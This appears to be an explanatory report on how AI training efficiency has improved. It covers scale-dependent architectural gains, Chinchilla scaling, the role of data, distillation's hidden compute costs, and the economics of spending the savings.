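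These and the change from LSTM to Transformer together gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, well short of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their individual gains. Among Transformers alone, reverting four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with a predicted 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components are designed to work together. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

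Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: twofold for mixture-of-experts networks, at most threefold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Mixture-of-experts networks send each token through only a few of many specialized parts. Together with the measured 7.9-fold gain, these estimates multiply to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained, so the researchers tested whether some gains were larger in larger runs.

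### Scaling runs with LSTMs and Transformers

For this test they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design across a range of sizes. They fitted a power law, with the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9, to the lowest loss at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ operations upward.

At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. According to the fitted curves, it needed about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

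Even the 29-fold figure seems to require some extrapolation. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM run would have used about 10¹⁷ operations, but the fitted curve doesn't reach a reducible loss of 2.5 until about 8 × 10¹⁷. The 7.9-fold figure is well within the range of the experiments.

Later changes to the Transformer made little difference to the exponent, which is 0.089 for the early-style version and 0.093 for the modern one. Taken literally, that gap would raise the multiplier by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with a doubling for the change from LSTM to Transformer. Training with AdamW instead of SGD also barely changed the exponent.

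### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. In units of single parameters, tokens and operations, their rule is approximately

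parameters = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

tokens = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later studies traced Kaplan's different result to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of each run.

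Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following the older rule, using DeepMind's formula for the reducible loss:

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 10²² operations, the two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.541 |
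| Chinchilla | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 0.449 |

Under Chinchilla scaling, the compute needed for a given reducible loss is proportional to that loss raised to the power −6.5. The multiplier is therefore (0.541 / 0.449)^6.5, or about 3.4. The same formulas give multipliers of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations, 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 18 at 10²⁴. The rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team studied but increasingly different ones in larger runs, so correcting the mistake saved little compute until developers had much more of it.

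This is a calculation, not an experiment. It takes DeepMind's formula as correct and assumes that developers switched from one rule to the other. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers chose the balance.

### The 3,360-fold total

Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the trend for notable models in 2023. The largest training runs that year used far more compute.

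| Change | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The three gains multiply to about 3,360. Because they multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, so the gain of 352, for example, accounts for 72% of the total (ln 352 / ln 3,360). The two scale-dependent changes together therefore account for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers attribute the difference to data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the fitted exponents, or many small improvements that they did not test.

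For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold over the whole period. Hardware efficiency that doubled every two years would improve 32-fold in ten years. A university group with a small budget would therefore have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips, while a company training large models gained a factor of thousands from the algorithms.

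The large multiplier also doesn't mean that anyone's compute use fell by that much. An LSTM matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations would have taken about 4 × 10²⁵, and nobody trained one. The better design made an otherwise impractical model feasible, but training it still took 1.3 × 10²² operations.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers how fast methods would have improved without larger training runs. The research group, which studies the transition to advanced AI, used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain shrinks to 155-fold, and the halving time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so the 13-month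 average is a poor guide to progress in most years.

### Fast progress against one reference and none against another

Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show how much the choice of reference method could matter. The researchers imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with compute growing at the historical rate of about fourfold a year. The developer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

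Both measurements are correct, but neither shows how quickly researchers invent better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, concludes that the well-known eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind of comparison. Byrnes guesses that, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to architectures, optimizers and the like have improved efficiency only about tenfold since 2018.

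The artifact matters most when people extrapolate. A developer that stops enlarging its training runs should not expect the old rate of improvement to continue, because part of that rate came from the enlargement. For someone who wants to match a particular old model, the target is fixed, so each new method can reduce the compute needed once, by a fixed factor. Using the method in larger runs does not increase the factor for that target.

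### Tests at two model sizes

Before Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divided advances into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. Its compute multipliers, estimated from published results, were largest for the compute-dependent advances: 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones. Among the compute-independent advances, rotary encoding and layer normalization each had a multiplier of about 1.7.

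Some of these classifications are doubtful. The 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained on different chips and differed in many other ways. Multi-query attention is in the dependent group although it saves no training compute. It reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, which matters more as models grow.

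Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps each.

| Change | Compute multiplier, 50 million parameters | Compute multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

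They think the results support their classification, since the last two methods hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. But the combined saving from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half when the model slightly more than doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with a constant multiplier.

The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542). Under the paper's definition, a method that reaches the baseline's loss within the same number of steps has a multiplier of at least 1, yet the paper reports multipliers below 1 for both. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention with fewer memory reads and writes, so its true multiplier is 1, but the smaller model showed a 6% gain, which gives an idea of the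 noise. Two sizes with one run each cannot establish a trend, and Gundlach and colleagues' fits across a dozen or more sizes are much better evidence.

### Doubts about the extrapolation

The main objection to the 3,360-fold total is that it lies far beyond the scale of the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Anson Ho, calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The gap between the exponents may change with scale, and the experiments could not detect such a change.

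Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated total gain over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept k fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though this version is less realistic because it also changes the losses they had measured. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain.

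The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for good settings at every size might narrow the gap or change the slope. In the tests they did run, a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, and removing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, they followed an earlier procedure and passed the LSTM's error signal back over only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer trained on passages of 128 tokens. That could have kept the LSTM from learning longer patterns.

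Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, and Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference between architectures on translation. The new result is therefore plausible, but it needs to be repeated with larger LSTMs.

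Other evidence suggests that the scale-dependent share could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later scaling studies, one that puts the gain at sevenfold for 10²² operations and another that puts it at twentyfold for 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but their figures differ so much that its size remains uncertain. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's forum post about its paper, suggests that some comparisons find a small gain because they give both kinds of model the same amount of text for each active parameter. A mixture-of-experts model needs more than an ordinary one, so these comparisons understate its advantage.

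The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning works better in larger models, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, but Forethought knows of no experiment that measures the effect cleanly. However, Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains cannot explain that improvement, and better data is a more likely cause.

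### Whether developers need large runs to find new methods

Much of the evidence is against Josephson's claim that developers need large amounts of compute to discover the most important methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute.

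About half of the 36 would have been possible if no project could use more operations than GPT-2's training run, and about half if no project could use more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine used a negligible number of operations, many because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. The Transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. GPT-6 Astra's training run used roughly 25 million times as many.

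The catalog leaves out failed experiments, methods that companies keep secret, and much of the later work that tested whether an idea still helped in larger models. As a result, it understates the compute that discovery took. But researchers who faced a cap on compute would probably use it more carefully, which would let them develop more than half of the listed innovations. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will be about 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

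Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in reply to Josephson. Greenblatt notes that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ operations or fewer. Small experiments are useful if researchers can predict from them how a method will do in large runs, even when the method works less well at small scale. A gain that grows steadily with compute is predictable. For multi-query attention, a simple calculation of memory use shows the benefit in advance.

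Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports this argument. They detected the Transformer's steeper slope in experiments whose final runs took three days on eight GPUs of a 2017 design. The Transformer was already several times better at the smallest scales they compared. If small runs can reveal a scale-dependent gain this clearly, developers do not need a huge run to find it, although they still need one to get the full benefit.

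Results from small models can mislead. Kaplan's rule was extrapolated from them and gave the wrong balance between model size and training data for large models. The mistake lasted two years. Later researchers traced part of it to how parameters were counted and how the learning-rate warm-up was set. They did this without frontier-scale runs, so more careful small experiments might have avoided the mistake. Developers report similar disappointments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

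Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also challenged Josephson's claim, arguing that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were close to frontier size. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Greenblatt accepts that compute matters for research and that today's secret methods may be harder to predict from small runs. He guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. That would make large infrastructure useful for research, but it is a much weaker claim than Josephson's.

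### Whether image networks show the same pattern

The image record contains little evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. The 44-fold improvement appeared in a training run of only about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. At a similar scale, Gundlach and colleagues find only about a 20-fold gain for language models, over a longer period. If their figures are right, small language models improved more slowly than image classifiers, contrary to the estimates that assume equal gains at every scale. But their 20-fold figure excludes gains from better data and tokenizers, so the difference may be smaller.

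Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate of progress would depend heavily on the accuracy target, and were surprised that the halving times at AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy were so close. If the main gains had grown strongly with compute, progress should have been faster at ResNet-50's accuracy, the harder target, although their check at that target was rough and could have missed a moderate effect. They also found that GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of training compute they plotted, so its advantage was present in the shorter runs too.

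ResNet comes closest to the language pattern. At AlexNet's accuracy, the scaled-down ResNet-50 was only slightly more efficient than GoogLeNet, but the full-size version reached a higher accuracy than GoogLeNet ever did. Residual connections may well help more in larger networks, since they are meant to make very deep networks workable. But Hernandez and Brown tested GoogLeNet at only one size, so their results cannot show whether the multiplier grows with compute.

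## The view that the gains come from better data and from larger models' outputs

None of the 44-fold gain for image classifiers came from better data, because every network was trained on the same photographs. Most estimates for language models compare models trained on different text. If a 2025 model matches a 2020 model with a tenth of the training compute, the saving may come from a better design, better text, or text generated by a larger model. In that last case, the estimate usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

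The fitted equations are weak evidence of this difference between the two fields. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu found almost no reduction in the data needed. For language, Epoch AI reports that most of the gain came from models needing less text to learn as much, which is what better text would produce. Epoch AI gives this result little weight because the error ranges were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

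### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a large part of the algorithmic progress forecasters have measured in recent years came from data. The main exceptions, which also depend heavily on the choice of data, are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training.

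Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which has a nearly identical design but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic (model-generated) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 also beat Alibaba's previous 72-billion-parameter model on 10 of 15 benchmarks before post-training.

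These comparisons do not isolate the effect of text quality, because Qwen3's text collection is also larger than Llama 2's, and training on more text takes more compute. The improvement is uneven. Millidge expects that Llama 2 is still more accurate about obscure forum posts from 2008. Better data of this kind reduces the compute needed for the abilities developers choose to measure, but may not reduce it for others.

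Developers have spent heavily on such data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI companies. Experts write questions and worked answers, and engineers build copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites OpenAI, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

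The argument applies best to estimates based on benchmarks. Synthetic mathematics problems can greatly raise a mathematics score, but they probably do little to help a model predict a Wikipedia article, which is closer to what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured. Better data may therefore help explain why recent benchmark studies find faster progress than the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found. Millidge presents little numerical evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes", but proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

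### Old and new recipes with old and new text

In September 2026, researchers published a version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

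The researchers trained combinations of these at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would have favored models whose training text resembled the test text. They then calculated how much more compute the 2019 version needed to reach the same score.

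| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Times per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 39 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 18 |

This is the closest language equivalent of the ImageNet retraining study. The language recipes improved 1.24-fold a year, more slowly than the 1.68-fold a year for image networks on fixed data. Better text raised the combined language rate to 1.57-fold a year. The recipe gain is also smaller than the roughly tenfold improvement since 2018 that Steven Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

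However, GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment does not measure the gain from switching to the Transformer, which may be the largest improvement in language-model design. Gundlach and colleagues measured that gain by training the Transformer and the earlier design on the same web text, so better data cannot explain it. Even if better data accounts for most of the gain in small runs since 2019, it may not account for most of the gain since 2012.

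The split between data and recipes is also less clear than the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 suggest. Their product is 44, but changing both the data and the recipe produced only a 15-fold gain, so the compute savings overlap considerably. The researchers concluded that the improvements were mostly independent, but they based this on benchmark scores, where adding a separate effect for each recipe and each text collection explained 88% of the variation.

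The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English, so a programming test might have reversed the order. They did little tuning beyond the learning rate and expect the true uncertainty in the recipe figures to be larger than the error bars suggest.

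The largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and filtering may help less at GPT-6 Astra's scale. A small model has little capacity, so poor text can crowd out useful text, while a large model may have room for both. Filtering also leaves less text to train on. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6 trillion and would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 600 times. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the value of having more text, which large runs need.

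The researchers think that model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. Large networks can become unstable during training, run out of memory or train too slowly. Changes to normalization, starting parameters and attention reduce these problems, but save little compute in a run that would have succeeded without them. The experiment also did not test synthetic or expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

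### Distillation and the compute it leaves out

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible token. For example, Google's 2018 language model BERT gives high probabilities to both "day" and "life" as the word that completes "the beginning of a beautiful". Ordinary training text would supply only one answer. Companies usually hide these probabilities from outside users, so competitors train on the generated text instead, and people now call this distillation too.

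Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out what a full count should include. With the usual approximation for the operations in a forward pass, their formula becomes:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they trained on. The three terms cover the student's training, the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Published figures for a small model usually include only its own training.

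In experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who has no teacher and needs only one small model does better to train it directly. Even when a teacher already exists, direct training matches distillation given enough compute, and larger students need more compute to reach that point.

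Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. Their model has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and scored 77.0 on a set of language tasks on which BERT scored 79.5. Training it took about 90 hours on eight GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, cite a BERT training run of 79 hours on 64 GPUs of the same general type, or 5,056 GPU-hours.

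| What the count includes | GPU-hours | Relative to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT alone | 720 | 0.14 |
| DistilBERT and BERT | 5,776 | 1.14 |
| DistilBERT and a tenth of BERT, if ten students share the teacher | 1,226 | 0.24 |

Training DistilBERT took one-seventh as much compute as training BERT, but DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so producing both took 14% more compute than producing BERT alone. Epoch AI says that DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's compute, but that figure seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Sanh and colleagues note that RoBERTa trained for a day on 1,024 GPUs, and DistilBERT's 720 GPU-hours are 2.9% of that. The sevenfold reduction is also not a saving at fixed performance, because DistilBERT scores lower than BERT.

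DistilBERT's quality depended heavily on its teacher, BERT. Sanh and colleagues initialized the student with every second layer of BERT, and its score fell by 3.7 points when they used random weights instead. Removing the teacher's predictions from the training objective lowered the score by 3.0 points, while removing the ordinary language-modeling task lowered it by only 0.3.

Meta's Llama 4 models show the same accounting problem at a much larger scale. Meta trained Maverick, a model it released in 2025, partly on the predictions of Behemoth, which was itself still in training. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Maverick uses 17 billion and trained on 22 trillion tokens, the figure in *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. A reference page titled *Llama 4* puts Behemoth's training text at more than 30 trillion tokens. The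 formula then gives:

| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to Maverick alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick's training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Maverick's training and Behemoth's predictions | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| All of these and Behemoth's training | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 30 |

The last row probably assigns too much compute to Maverick, because Meta also used Behemoth to train Scout and could reuse predictions that Behemoth made during its own training. But Meta never released Behemoth, so a list of released models would include Maverick's 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations and omit Behemoth's much larger training run.

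Figures for post-training can mislead in the same way. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that distilling small models took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full post-training process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures as 1,800 and 17,920 GPU-hours, and reports that the distilled model also scored higher on a mathematics competition, 74.4% against 67.6%. Neither GPU-hour figure includes the student's pre-training or any of the teacher's training.

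Unlike a better design, distillation is hard to use for building a stronger frontier model, because the developer of the strongest existing model has no stronger teacher. Epoch AI notes that effective compute is only partly valid as a concept in this case. Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues saw in some experiments, but distillation mainly saves compute for developers who come later.

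### Fast progress without known distillation

Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of sixfold yearly progress excludes models known to be distilled, and Epoch AI cites such results as a reason to doubt that data and distillation account for the whole gain. But this excludes only distillation that developers disclose, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that even OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

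A saving from distillation is also hard to repeat. If every small model already learns from the best available teacher, distillation makes training no more efficient unless the technique or the teachers improve. Wider use of distillation could speed up measured progress for a few years, but a steady yearly fall in the compute needed requires some other source of improvement.

In much recent distillation, the teacher is no larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how developers train several copies of one model, each with reinforcement learning in a single field such as mathematics or programming, and then distill the copies into one model. DeepSeek-V4 was made this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten such teachers. A full count of training compute should still include the teachers' training, but it would not include a teacher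 many times the student's size.

### How far followers depend on leaders

If small models learn from large ones, a company can match last year's abilities at low cost only because another company paid for the larger run. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, shows how large the difference can be. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller Qwen models. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that takes

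6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about one five-thousandth of R1's training compute, excluding the much larger amount that Alibaba had used to pre-train the student.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
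| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the MATH score but loses more than half of the score on each of the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation into these models reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. For broad ability, it guesses that the reduction is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. That would narrow the gap between leading American companies and Chinese ones such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI but not close it, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two combined.

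In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, considers DeepSeek's share of about 150,000 exchanges negligible. MiniMax and Moonshot may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve post-training noticeably. By comparison, one of the main post-training datasets for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because a company short of chips can pay for a competitor's model to generate its training data.

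Still, Lambert and Millidge think that people exaggerate how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge explains that developers use the copied text mainly to give a model a start in reasoning, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek had already shown with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without this start, though less efficiently. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 probably came out too early to learn from Claude Fable 5.

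The performance of these models does not show how much they depend on larger models' outputs, because a model can outperform its teacher in one field and still have needed the teacher to get there. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1.

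Followers also need substantial compute. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, and Lambert points out that another company's model cannot supply them. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying the leaders has not removed the need for research.

The leading developers train their models on work by people. Millidge describes the work that American companies buy from experts as distillation from humans, and suspects that Chinese companies copy other models instead because doing so is much cheaper. Forethought expects expert work to become less useful for training as models surpass the experts. Developers would then need their models to produce better examples than any person can, for instance by working longer on each problem, so improving the data would take more compute.

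## The view that savings are spent on stronger models and wider use

Better methods and data let a developer train last year's model for less money. The developer can keep the savings or spend them on a stronger model and serving more people. According to the economic explanation, language-model developers spend them, because a stronger model is worth more to them than a cheaper one.

### Amodei's cost curve

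Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains the argument with made-up figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 halves these costs, so the 40% model now costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such innovations, many with a multiplier of about 1.2, some about 2, and a few about 10.

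If efficiency doubles, a company that had planned to spend $100 million on a model that does 60% of the tasks could train it for half the price. Amodei says that companies train a smarter model instead, because more intelligent systems are so valuable. Another tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD. In this example, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so doubling efficiency adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points, and the $100 million model does 66% of the tasks.

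Competition also pushes developers to spend their savings on stronger models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A developer that used its savings only to lower the price of last year's abilities would soon be competing with models that people can run at home.

### When a lower cost raises total spending

Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. When the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the paradox in early 2025, when investors feared that efficient training would reduce demand for chips. In an essay that year, Epoch AI agreed with his conclusion but doubted the analogy. Most studies of energy find that the rebound is too small to raise total use. Better fuel economy has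 mostly just cut drivers' costs, while water efficiency has often led people to use more water.

The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. A simple demand formula is

units of AI work bought = k × price^(−ε)

where k sets the size of the market and ε is the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by about 2%. Halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(ε − 1). Suppose customers buy 100 units at $1 each, and the price then falls to 50 cents:

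| Elasticity | Units bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | $71 |
| 1 | 200 | $100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | $141 |
| 2 | 400 | $200 |

If the price fell because each unit of work takes half as much compute, total compute changes in the same proportion as spending. Providers need 29% less compute than before at an elasticity of 0.5, and twice as much at an elasticity of 2.

Epoch AI's essay uses a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things, such as human labor, as AI gets cheaper. While AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity is nearly equal to the price elasticity, and the dividing line is again 1.

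As ordinary computing got cheaper, spending on it first rose and then fell as a share of the economy. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but the share fell after the dot-com crash, even as costs kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second cell phone is little use to someone who already has one.

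According to the essay, AI will escape this pattern if it can do many people's jobs. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so AI that could replace workers in general might support a hundredfold increase in spending on compute. If AI instead stalled at the level of early-2025 chatbots, further efficiency gains would reduce spending once most people had a good chatbot. The long-run prediction therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

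### Abilities with and without a ceiling

The same reasoning applies to a training budget. A developer should raise the budget until another million dollars adds only a million dollars of value. Let E be effective spending, the budget in millions of dollars times the compute multiplier. The table uses three invented formulas for a model's value, each of which makes $100 million the best budget under the old methods.

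| As effective spending grows, the model's value | Value ($ million) | Best budget, old methods | Best budget, methods twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaches a ceiling | 1,000 − 10,000 / E | $100 million | $71 million |
| rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase | 100 × ln E | $100 million | $100 million |
| keeps rising strongly | 20 × √E | $100 million | $200 million |

An image benchmark resembles the top row. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and few users need the last points, which take by far the most compute. A developer whose classifier is good enough for its purpose has reason to keep the savings. Programming and research resemble the bottom row more closely, because a model that can work reliably for a week can do jobs that one limited to an hour cannot.

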